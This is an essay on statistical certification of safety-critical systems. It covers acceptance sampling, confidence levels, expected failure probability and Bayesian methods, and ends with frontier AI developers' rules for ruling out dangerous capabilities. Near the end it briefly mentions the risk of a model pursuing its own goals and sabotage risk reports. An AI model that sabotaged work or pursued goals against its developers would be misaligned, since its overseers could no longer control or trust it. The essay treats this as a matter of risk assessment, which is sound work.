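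When the rule is to pass any system whose observed failure rate is no higher than the bound, a system whose true rate is exactly at the bound has a roughly even chance of passing a large test. With a 1% bound, it passes 74% of the time with 100 trials, 58% with 1,000 and 53% with 10,000. More trials bring the chance closer to 50% but not below it. The Chinese standard's check, which allows 100 unacceptable outputs in 1,000 questions, passes a model exactly at its 10% limit about 53% of the time.

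*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for an index manufacturers use to approve suppliers. The index is the distance from a process's average output to the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations. Buyers commonly require an estimated value of at least 1.33, based on 20 to 50 measurements. If the true value is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. With 32 measurements, a process whose true value is within about 0.05 of the threshold gets the wrong verdict more than 30% of the time.

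To see how often this matters, they took 880 measured dimensions from a manufacturing dataset, with 32 measurements of each, and resampled every set 5,000 times. Most dimensions were far from the threshold, and the median flip rate for the verdict was zero. But for 7.8% of the dimensions, the verdict flipped in more than a fifth of the resamples.

Jiang and Yang propose a safety margin that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 32 measurements, a supplier would need an estimated index of 1.62 instead of 1.33, which cuts the chance of approving a borderline process from 50% to about 5%. This is essentially a 95% confidence requirement. A process whose true index is 1.62 now passes only about half the time, but that process is better than the buyer needs, so after an unlucky result the supplier may lose a contract, but the buyer isn't left with bad parts. A supplier who objects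 can pay for more measurements. With 320 of them, the margin falls to about 0.09.

### Why a near miss needs so much evidence

GS and colleagues calculated how many test episodes, or complete attempts at a task, their CORE-RL method needs to certify with 90% confidence that control software fails in no more than 5% of episodes.

| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
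| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

The number of trials needed climbs steeply as a system's true failure rate approaches the bound, because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Halving the gap between the true rate and the bound takes about four times as many trials. By the usual normal approximation, a system that fails 3% of the time needs about 620 trials for a 90% chance of certification against the 5% bound. At a true rate of 4% it needs about 2,800, and at 4.5% about 11,900.

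The same problem arises when testers want to show that one option beats another. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents recover from failures partway through a task, for example by retrying or handing over to another agent, and tested a rule for certifying which recovery action works best. When the best action's success rate was 40 percentage points ahead, 128 runs were enough to certify it 97.9% of the time. With a 6-point lead, the rule certified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs. Scaling by the inverse square of the gap suggests that reaching 97.9% with the smaller lead would take about 5,700 runs.

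A confidence target makes developers aim for a failure rate well below the official bound, and the fewer trials they can afford, the further below it they have to aim. Supporters may regard that as a useful safety margin. But two developers with equally good systems can get different verdicts because one has a larger testing budget.

### Statistical release gates for AI

GS and colleagues used CORE-RL on twelve agents, trained with four methods on three simulated robot tasks. They counted an episode as a failure if the agent didn't complete the task or broke the safety limits too often. After 10,000 episodes per agent without added noise, only two of the twelve met the 5% bound.

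One simulated car failed in 4.60% of episodes, which is under the bound, but it was not certified because its upper confidence limit was 5.10%. The limit was that high because GS and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. They wanted 90% confidence in all their certificates at once, across nine combinations of sensor and steering noise, so they divided the 10% error allowance by nine. If they had tested only the noise-free setting at 90% confidence, the limit would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. The correction makes sense for a buyer who plans to rely on every certified combination, but a buyer who cared about only one setting, and had chosen it beforehand, wouldn't need it.

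*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies a one-sided confidence limit to question-answering models. The tester asks each question several times, such as ten, takes the most frequent answer, and checks it against a labelled set. The model's reliability level is the share of questions on which that answer is acceptable, with a small correction. Across five models and five benchmarks, this level ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

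These levels are point estimates. Mouzouni found that an estimate from a single labelled set of 82 or 500 questions is too high 40% to 47% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower limits were 1.5 to 8.5 points below the estimates. A company that required 95% reliability could therefore approve a model based on its point estimate but reject it based on its lower limit, using the same answers.

A tester needs a way to record that the evidence is insufficient. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives AI agents one of three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of trials gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 trials and passes after 200.

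An inconclusive verdict stops people from treating a lack of proof as proof of a defect, but someone still has to decide whether to deploy the agent. CORE-RL blocks deployment unless the agent is certified. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents. By default, it promotes a new version unless the estimated probability that quality has dropped by more than 3 points is at least 50%. In simulations where the new version was worse, a stricter profile still promoted it 22% to 35% of the time, compared with 29% to 42% for a naive gate. This is probably partly because these companies' test sets are small, with tens to a few hundred cases. Calculating uncertainty can't help much if the gate still promotes new versions when the evidence is weak.

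Better evidence costs money. Bhardwaj estimates that running a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each costs $25,000 to $75,000 each time developers check a change, based on 5,000 agent runs at $5 to $15 per run.

### Is the confidence level arbitrary?

Critics point out that 95% confidence is only a convention, and it seems odd for a system's deployment to depend on one. A regulator who requires 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% needs 230 trials without a failure, while one who requires 99% confidence needs 459.

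Supporters can reply that a rule with no stated confidence level still implies one. If the rule only compares the observed rate with the bound, a system whose true rate equals the bound has about a 50% chance of passing, which amounts to a confidence level of roughly 50%. Hardly anyone would defend that figure if they had to write it down. Stating the level lets people debate it before the results come in.

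The confidence level can also be calculated rather than set by habit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of mistake would be. I think this answers the objection that the level must be arbitrary, though few of the AI gates above include such a calculation.

A more damaging criticism is that the stated level can give a false sense of precision, because it covers only sampling error. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that collecting more observations won't correct a biased judge or an unrepresentative mix of uses. Mouzouni found that a language model judge that graded each answer once approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers. If the judge in the 230-trial test misses half of all failures, recording no failures supports an upper bound of only 2% on the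 failure rate, even though the calculation gives 1%.

*READY or Not* (2026) has a related difficulty with its overall 95% lower limit. Its method lets an AI system handle the cases it scores highly and sends the rest to human reviewers. The limit combines a measured success rate for the AI's cases with an assumed rate for the reviewers, and the 95% confidence does not cover the assumed rate. The report on the method discloses this, but a reader who saw only the final figure could easily miss it.

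### Testing until something passes

Littlewood and Wright warned that a developer who can keep retaking a test will eventually pass. Under the 230-trial plan, a system with a 1% failure rate has a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts, and about a 90% chance in 22. The record of the passing attempt looks just like one from a system that passed the first time.

Extending a test similarly raises the chance that unreliable software passes, and is easier to do without noticing. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by running more episodes only when certification still looks feasible. Suppose a buyer follows their table, accepting after 45 clean episodes, otherwise after 77 with at most one failure, then after 105 with at most two, then after 132 with at most three. Software that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing each check on its own,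 but about a 20% chance of passing at least one of the four. Bhardwaj's agent, tested at 50, 100 and then 200 trials, would get three chances to pass if the tester used an ordinary 95% interval at each step.

The simplest reply is to fix the whole test plan beforehand, including the system version, the number of trials, the failures allowed and the number of attempts. In *READY or Not*, the testers use one set of data to choose the score above which the AI handles a case, then freeze that score before testing it on 375 held-out cases. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) uses a decision rule that the testers sealed in advance, with 95% limits and three permitted outcomes: supported, refuted or inconclusive.

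A regulator can let a developer take the zero-failure test up to seven times, and still keep the total consumer's risk at 10%, by allowing each attempt a seventh of that risk. Each test then needs 423 trials without a failure instead of 230. Dividing the risk this way is slightly stricter than necessary, but it is easy to explain and works even if the attempts are not independent.

Acceptance sampling can also be done in several stages. In a double plan, the first sample can lead to acceptance, rejection or a second sample, and the designer calculates the two risks for both stages together. NIST describes sequential plans as the extreme case, in which the inspector decides after every item whether to accept, reject or continue. Sequential plans usually need fewer trials on average, but nobody knows beforehand how long a particular test will take.

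The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test. After each trial, the tester updates a ratio comparing how well two failure rates fit the results so far, and stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits. The limits account for these repeated checks. Bhardwaj uses this test to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that has dropped to 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 trials in either case, though the paper's example lists 52 and 34. A test with a fixed number of trials and the same two risks needs about 100.

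Sequential methods don't always save effort. Mouzouni tried a rule that lets testers stop sampling once they are 95% confident which answer a model gives most often. The rule needed at least 53 samples per question, far more than the ten or so a tester would normally collect.

None of these corrections can account for official tests that a developer runs but doesn't report, so the regulator needs to run the test or keep a record of every attempt. Private rehearsals are less of a problem, because if a developer practises on its own questions and then runs one official test with fresh ones, a system at the RQL still has only a 10% chance of passing. That chance can rise if the developer chooses which result counts or trains the system on the official questions.

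New versions are harder to deal with because each one is a different system, which arguably justifies a fresh test. If a developer submits twenty versions that each fail 1% of the time, about two will pass the 230-trial plan, even if every test is run honestly. ISO's switching rules partly address this problem. A regulator could require more trials from a developer whose recent versions had failed, then return to the normal plan after a run of good results.

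## The case for combining both in one probability

Suppose a rule requires only that assessors be 95% sure a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The rule doesn't limit how often the system may fail if they are wrong. With 95% confidence, the system would pass whether its failure rate in that case was one in 500 demands or one in two.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a proper assessment of risk has to include the assessors' own doubt, and that probability is the right measure of it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the system wants to know how likely it is to fail the next time it is needed. If $f(p)$ describes the assessor's credence in each possible pfd, that probability is

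$$\int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp,$$

which is the expected pfd. Doubt about the rate is already inside this number, so it needs no separate confidence level. Engineers can also multiply it along a chain of protections, like any other failure rate. For the worker standing next to the vessel, it makes no difference whether the shutdown system fails because of a known weakness or because the assessors misjudged it.

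### Two systems with opposite verdicts

Here is an invented example. An assessor gives System A a 96% chance of having a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a 4% chance of having a pfd of 0.5, perhaps because of a design error that nobody has found. System B certainly has a pfd of 2 in 1,000. Under the rule "below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence", read as a credence, A passes and B fails. But A's expected pfd is

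$$0.96 \times 10^{-4} + 0.04 \times 0.5 \approx 0.02,$$

so on the next demand A is about ten times as likely to fail as B. Nearly all of that comes from the 4% that the confidence rule permits.

A pfd of 0.5 is plausible even for a system that has passed a serious review. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give two cases of expensive, heavily checked software that was less reliable than expected. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

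However, a little testing can change the expected pfd a lot. If A completes four trials without a failure, the chance that it is the bad version drops from 4% to about 0.26%, and its expected pfd falls to 0.0014, which is lower than B's. Someone who needs protection tonight should therefore choose B, but if they have an afternoon to spare, they should test A first.

### How doubt raises the average

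Most real doubts are spread over a range of values. An assessor who thinks a pfd is about 0.003 can't be wrong by much on the low side, since it can't go below zero, but it could easily be ten times higher. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled this with a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale. If $\sigma$ measures its spread, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{most likely value}} = e^{1.5\sigma^2},$$

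so the average rises as the assessor becomes less sure, even if the most likely value stays the same.

They fixed the most likely pfd at 0.003, in the middle of the SIL 2 band, and varied the spread. Their formulas give these averages:

| Credence that the system is SIL 2 or better | Expected pfd |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0047 |
| 90% | 0.0054 |
| 80% | 0.0070 |
| 67% | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.018 |

Once the credence falls below about 67%, the expected pfd is above 0.01, which is in the SIL 1 range, even though the most likely value is still in SIL 2. This supports the assessors' habit of downgrading a doubtful system by one level.

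The model depends on doubt being lopsided, so an experiment tested whether experts really think this way. Twelve experts from several European countries judged one safety function of a system used as a case study in nuclear research. They gave estimates four times, after a 20-minute presentation, after asking for more information, after seeing everyone's answers, and after a discussion. Three remained doubters and gave the system a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better, yet their expected pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with SIL 1. That is nearly twice the lognormal model's figure for 90% confidence, which suggests that even the more confident experts took seriously the chance that the system was very bad.

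Bloomfield and colleagues wanted to show only that doubts are lopsided, and twelve people and one system can't establish much more than that. The panel's disagreement also raises the question of whose expectation should count. If the nine believers' figure was 0.01 and the three doubters had each said 0.1 (an invented figure), an equal-weight average would be 0.0325, and the three doubters would account for most of it. A rule requiring 70% confidence could have left the doubters' figures out entirely.

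A limit on the average can be looser than a confidence rule. With a lognormal distribution, the chance that the pfd lies below its mean depends only on the spread, and it is 67% in the boundary case above. A regulator who replaced "95% confidence in SIL 2" with "expected pfd in SIL 2" would therefore relax the rule for systems like that one and tighten it for System A.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this choice when they wrote guidance on changes to reactors. They considered three options (Callan, 1997, *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*): compare the mean risk with the limit, require a stated confidence such as 95%, or check the mean against one limit and the 95th percentile against a looser one. They found no clear theoretical advantage in any of these and recommended the mean, chiefly because the Commission's safety goals had been written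 with means in mind. In typical reactor studies the mean fell around the 70th to 80th percentile, so using it was roughly equivalent to requiring 70% to 80% confidence.

The third revision of the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 still uses the mean. For doubts that analysts can't express as a distribution, the NRC wants separate studies of how other reasonable assumptions would change the answer. It also accepts that the size of a risk nobody has analysed is hard or impossible to determine. The NRC's mean therefore includes less doubt than the expected pfd that Bloomfield and colleagues have in mind.

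### The worst case behind a single stated belief

Few experts can describe their credence in every possible pfd. They may only be willing to say something like "I am 99% sure it's below 1 in 10,000." Let $y$ be the bound and $x$ the doubt, here 1%. The most pessimistic distribution consistent with that statement puts all of the 99% exactly at the bound and all of the 1% on a system that fails every time. The expected pfd can then be no higher than

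$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

For this expert, that is about 0.0101, a hundred times the bound. The doubt contributes almost all of it.

This result matters because engineers often leave a safety margin by arguing for a stronger claim than they need. Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s, originally required a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or better from its protection software. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant could rely more on the simpler hardware backup. At one stage people seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to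 treat as true.

Under the bound, an expert who argues for $10^{-4}$ to justify relying on $10^{-3}$ can have a doubt of at most about 0.0009, so they must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. To justify relying on $10^{-5}$, the expert needs more than 99.999% confidence in a claim stronger than $10^{-5}$. Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts would hardly ever express such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

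Much of this severity comes from assuming that a system which misses the bound fails every time. If the expert were certain that the pfd was no worse than 1 in 100, about 91% confidence in $10^{-4}$ would be enough to rely on $10^{-3}$, rather than 99.91%. Bloomfield and colleagues mention limits of this kind but consider them harder to defend. Even so, the difference is so large that an assessor should probably put more effort into establishing how bad the system could be and less into refining the main claim.

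### What a clean record adds

One successful demand rules out a system that fails every time. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in the 2011 paper, uses this fact. The assessor states one belief, such as 95% confidence in a bound, and leaves the rest of the distribution open. After each clean trial, the method finds the distribution consistent with that belief that gives the highest expected pfd. The worst case is then a system unreliable enough to raise the expected pfd but reliable enough to have plausibly passed the trials so far. After $n$ clean trials, its pfd is very roughly 1 in $n$.

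Bishop and colleagues calculated the worst-case expected pfd for an expert whose bound is 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005.

| Clean demands | 90% confident at the start | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00069 | 0.00054 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

An expert who starts 95% confident needs only 50 failure-free demands to bring the expected probability of failure on demand below 1 in 1,000. The classical zero-failure test needs 2,995 trials to support the same bound at 95% confidence.

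The Bayesian method looks so much better in that comparison because the two results answer different questions. In the least favourable case, those 50 demands raise the expert's credence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 only from 95% to 95.1%, and raising it to 99% would take about 3,300. A short test rules out very unreliable systems, which contribute most to the average, but gives little evidence against slightly substandard ones, which mostly determine the confidence level. Fifty demands can therefore reasonably satisfy someone who cares about the next demand, but not someone who has to certify that the system meets its specification.

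*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the most pessimistic distribution also depends on the question. If an assessor uses the distribution that is worst for the average to calculate a confidence level, or the reverse, any error makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies.

The table also helps make concrete the principle that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable. Because the expected pfd includes doubt, evidence can reduce the accepted risk even when it leaves the most likely pfd unchanged, and people can compare that reduction with the cost of the evidence. In the 95% column, the first 50 demands cut the expected pfd by about 0.05, while the next 950 cut it by less than 0.0004, so at some point another test isn't worth its cost. Bishop and colleagues point out that the UK nuclear industry's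 safety assessment principles, reissued in 2006, require independent "confidence-building" work.

The figures in the table never fall below 0.0005, however long the system runs without failure, because the expert has given no credence to any particular value under the bound. Most people would find that too cautious after a million successful demands. One remedy is for the expert to state a credence that the system has no dangerous faults. If the expert is 90% confident in the bound and 50% confident in perfection, 1,000 demands without failure bring the worst-case average down to 0.00019. A claim of perfection can be plausible for a small program with a simple job and a formal proof, but it is much harder to make for software that has learned its behaviour from data.

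Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, apply the method to neural networks that no longer change after training. The starting belief might be a credence in a bound, a limit on the average pfd, or a credence that the network will pass a certain number of tests. They hope to get such beliefs from how developers built, trained and verified the network, but they leave open how to turn that evidence into a trustworthy percentage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions to systems that change, in which safe operation before an update supports claims about the new version if assessors have grounds to think the update was an improvement.

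### Backup claims

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, asks what a passenger should think of a newly certified airliner. Suppose 90% of new models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, as certified, but 10% turn out to have a probability of 1 in 100. Without further information, the risk on a flight is bounded by

$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}.$$

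The certified rate hardly affects the combined probability. If the manufacturer proved a rate a thousand times lower with the same 90% confidence, the result would still be about 1 in 1,000.

A backup claim, a weaker bound that holds even if the main argument is wrong, does help. Strigini's example is an engineer who says that if the claim of $10^{-7}$ were wrong, other facts about the aircraft would still support $10^{-4}$. If the backup claim is certain, the risk falls to about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower. If it also has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 9,000. Safety analyses often contain such material, which would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. Regulators like to see it, and Strigini thinks they are right to want it.

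A backup claim helps most at the start. As accident-free flights accumulate, the flight record alone makes high accident rates implausible, and after about 10,000 flights a backup claim of $10^{-4}$ adds little. But the early period can be long. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example in which people are 80% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 missions. They need about 1,000 accident-free missions before they can believe that the risk on the next one is below 1 in 10,000.

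The same reasoning applies to safety cases for AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* separates the probability of safety that a claim states from confidence in the argument for it, and points out that a developer could make a very strong claim or settle for a weaker one that it can support with more confidence. A formula from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, can decide between them:

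$$R = P_{ok} R_{ok} + (1-P_{ok}) R_{\neg ok}.$$

Here $P_{ok}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{ok}$ is the risk if it is correct, and $R_{\neg ok}$ is the risk if it is wrong. As an invented example, suppose the chance of serious harm is 20% if the argument is wrong. A claim of 0.1% risk that the assessors hold with 90% confidence gives an overall risk of 2.1%. A claim of 1% risk held with 98% confidence gives 1.4%. The second decision is safer, even though its claimed risk is ten times higher.

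### Disputed priors

Everything above depends on credences that people can dispute. Suppose two assessors of System A agree about the good version, but one puts the chance of the bad version at 4% and the other at 0.1%. Their expected pfds are 0.02 and 0.0006, on opposite sides of a limit of 1 in 1,000. Ten trials without a failure would settle the disagreement, because they would bring both figures close to 1 in 10,000. If the limit were 1 in a million and the assessors disagreed about the chance of a pfd of 1 in 10,000, they would need tens of thousands of trials. A few trials can resolve disagreements about gross defects, but the most demanding safety claims usually depend on the chance of much smaller defects.

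Some assessors avoid the argument by choosing a distribution for mathematical convenience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions, which can largely determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference removes most of these assumptions but keeps the expert's one stated belief. In the table above, after 50 clean demands, an expert who started 90% confident still misses a limit of 1 in 1,000, while one who started 95% confident meets it. Probably no one can reliably tell 90% confidence from 95%.

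A developer with a product to release also has an incentive to conclude that it is 95% confident. Acceptance sampling has an advantage here because the parties can agree on a test without agreeing on their prior beliefs. A regulator who wanted to use expected pfd would probably have to supply the prior, or at least make the developer commit to one before testing.

Other critics doubt that numbers belong in these judgements at all. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found that these could produce absurd results. In one example, averaging the confidence in two supporting claims, 95% and 50%, gives 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since a tenth of the evidence would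 deserve less confidence than the whole. They also want reviewers to reject logically unsound arguments before calculating anything.

That is a fair answer to the counterexamples, but it only shows that the arithmetic gives sensible results when people put in sensible numbers. It doesn't show that claims held with 95% confidence are true 95% of the time. Practitioners seem to share this worry, as few of those in the surveys Bloomfield and Rushby cite showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods.

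Part of the resistance may be psychological. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, suggest that people can accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents but are uneasy about being uncertain of that probability. They also wonder whether the fiction that a verified claim is simply true might have social benefits, such as preventing some kinds of corruption. As a remedy, they propose studying how often past safety claims proved wrong, and by how much. Aircraft and reactors have decades of records, but frontier AI has very few, so $P_{ok}$ and $R_{\neg ok}$ would be closer to guesses.

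### Many copies with one unknown rate

A single probability is enough to decide about one demand but can be badly misleading about thousands of them, because every copy of a piece of software shares the same faults. This also applies to AI, since a model serving customers in 10,000 places is usually one set of trained weights.

Two hypothetical systems have the same expected probability of failure on demand (pfd), 1 in 1,000. The first is known to have exactly that pfd. The second has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of having a pfd of 1 in 10. A company installs 10,000 copies of one of these systems, and each copy faces one demand on the first day. In this example, the copies fail independently of each other once the pfd is fixed.

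| | Known pfd of 1 in 1,000 | 99% chance of never failing, 1% chance of failing 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures | about 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Chance of more than 500 failures | practically zero | 1% |

With the known system, the company is almost certain to have a handful of failures. With the uncertain one, it will probably have none, but there is a 1 in 100 chance of about 1,000 failures in a day. If those failures are car breakdowns, many people would prefer the uncertain system. If they are failures of hospital equipment or power stations, a thousand at once could be far worse than ten a day for a hundred days, since there would be no spare capacity. The expected pfd is the same for both systems. How much worse a mass failure is depends on the losses involved.

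Shared uncertainty also undermines multiplication, which was one of the main attractions of using a single number. Suppose two sites each run a copy and each faces one demand. Multiplying the expected pfds gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. This is correct for the known system, but for the uncertain one the real figure is

$$0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 10^{-4},$$

a hundred times higher. Bishop and colleagues give a related warning about a single system that has to survive many demands. An assessor who plugs the expected pfd into the formula for $m$ successes in a row gets the wrong answer, and should average the chance of surviving all $m$ demands instead. In the example, the shortcut gives the uncertain system a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through the first day without a failure, when it really has a 99% chance. The average therefore exaggerates the danger of having any failure and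 hides the danger of having very many.

A confidence target set far out in the tail can detect risks that don't show up in the average. A rule requiring 99.5% credence that the pfd is below 1 in 100 would accept the known system and reject the uncertain one. The NRC staff's option of checking both the mean and a high percentile has the same advantage, but the 95th percentile they considered would not reveal a 1% chance of disaster.

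A company can also reduce the danger by running one copy of the uncertain system through 50 demands before installing the rest. The bad version has a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in that trial. If there are no failures, the chance of a mass failure after full release drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 19,000. The same trial would be pointless for the known system, because there is nothing left to learn about it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) accepts a release based on expected safety, despite real uncertainty, only if feedback after release can be relied on to reduce that uncertainty aggressively.

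In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such a release can safely grow. They replace the expected pfd with the probability of having no accidents over a stated amount of future operation, again using the worst case consistent with one stated belief. If a company wants to be 95% sure of no accidents over five times as much operation as it has already completed safely, its assessors must have been about 92% confident at the start that the design has no dangerous faults. With a constant number of copies, that much operation takes five times as long as the operation so far. If new copies enter service at a steady rate, it is reached in only about one and a half times as long, and the company has to keep checking that it isn't growing faster than its evidence supports.

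*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk on self-driving vehicles, concludes that phased deployment and "probably perfect" arguments won't work the way their supporters hope. One reason for concern is that the accident risk depends heavily on the starting belief. If the assessors should have been 50% confident in a faultless design instead of 92%, the same clean record and fivefold extension would leave up to a 35% chance of an accident instead of 5%.

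## The case for acting unless danger is ruled out

Frontier AI has no long safety record on which to base an initial estimate of its risk, and developers can't wait for attacks to provide one if the aim is to prevent them. Several developers therefore name a capability threshold, test the model, and apply stronger safeguards unless they can rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

The default determines who has the burden of proof. If safeguards applied only once someone had shown that a model was dangerous, a developer could avoid them by running a few weak tests and finding nothing. If safeguards apply unless danger is ruled out, a developer with no evidence has to apply them, and one that wants to skip them has to pay for the testing. The developer is usually also the only party with full access to the model.

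### A confidence target with the number left out

Let $q$ be the assessors' credence that the model has reached the threshold. The rule is to apply the safeguards unless

$$q \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest doubt that still counts as "ruled out". If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the assessors have to be 95% sure that the model is below the threshold. This is a confidence target, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a value for $\varepsilon$ in its published framework.

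Suppose the assessors put $q$ at 30%. A rule that required 95% confidence in danger before imposing safeguards would let the model go without them, while a rule that required 95% confidence in safety before waiving them would not. The two rules disagree whenever $q$ is between 5% and 95%, so the choice of default probably matters more than the exact threshold. The threshold still matters because if $q$ is 3%, danger is ruled out at $\varepsilon$ = 5% but not at $\varepsilon$ = 1%, and two teams using different thresholds could make opposite decisions from the same evidence.

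Most tests are better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help in making one, but a model that can answer them may still be useless in the laboratory.

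This also explains why ruling out danger gets harder as models improve. Suppose assessors think, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass their test 99% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, their credence in danger falls to about 0.3%, which is low enough for almost any $\varepsilon$. A few years later, even harmless models can give the textbook answers and pass 95% of the time. A pass now leaves the credence at about 21%, barely above the initial 20%. The test now barely separates the two kinds of model, so the developer has to find a harder one or apply the safeguards.

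### From "rule out" to "strong argument"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted this burden of proof in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. If it couldn't make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

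Anthropic first took this approach in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional.

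A threshold for automated AI research was harder to rule out. If a model crossed it, the policy required Anthropic to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day.

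That was a sensible compromise, since the company did much of the work that a crossing would have required. However, the rule-out standard had no number attached, so "increasingly difficult" could mean that Anthropic's credence in a crossing had risen from 1% to 3%, or from 5% to 30%. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had narrowly met the standard or narrowly missed it.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original version, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3 instead describes the "strong argument" that a developer should make at each threshold. For the lower biological threshold, for example, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly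 more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can make this argument about a very capable model if the safeguards are good enough, so the developer no longer has to show that the model lacks the ability to help cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them unilaterally, because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

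Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such arguments, it will match their overall level of risk reduction before going ahead. Neither commitment applies when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which is probably the usual situation. This changes the burden of proof, since doubt about a model used to count in favour of safeguards, and the company now has no duty to wait if it is unsure about its competitors. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

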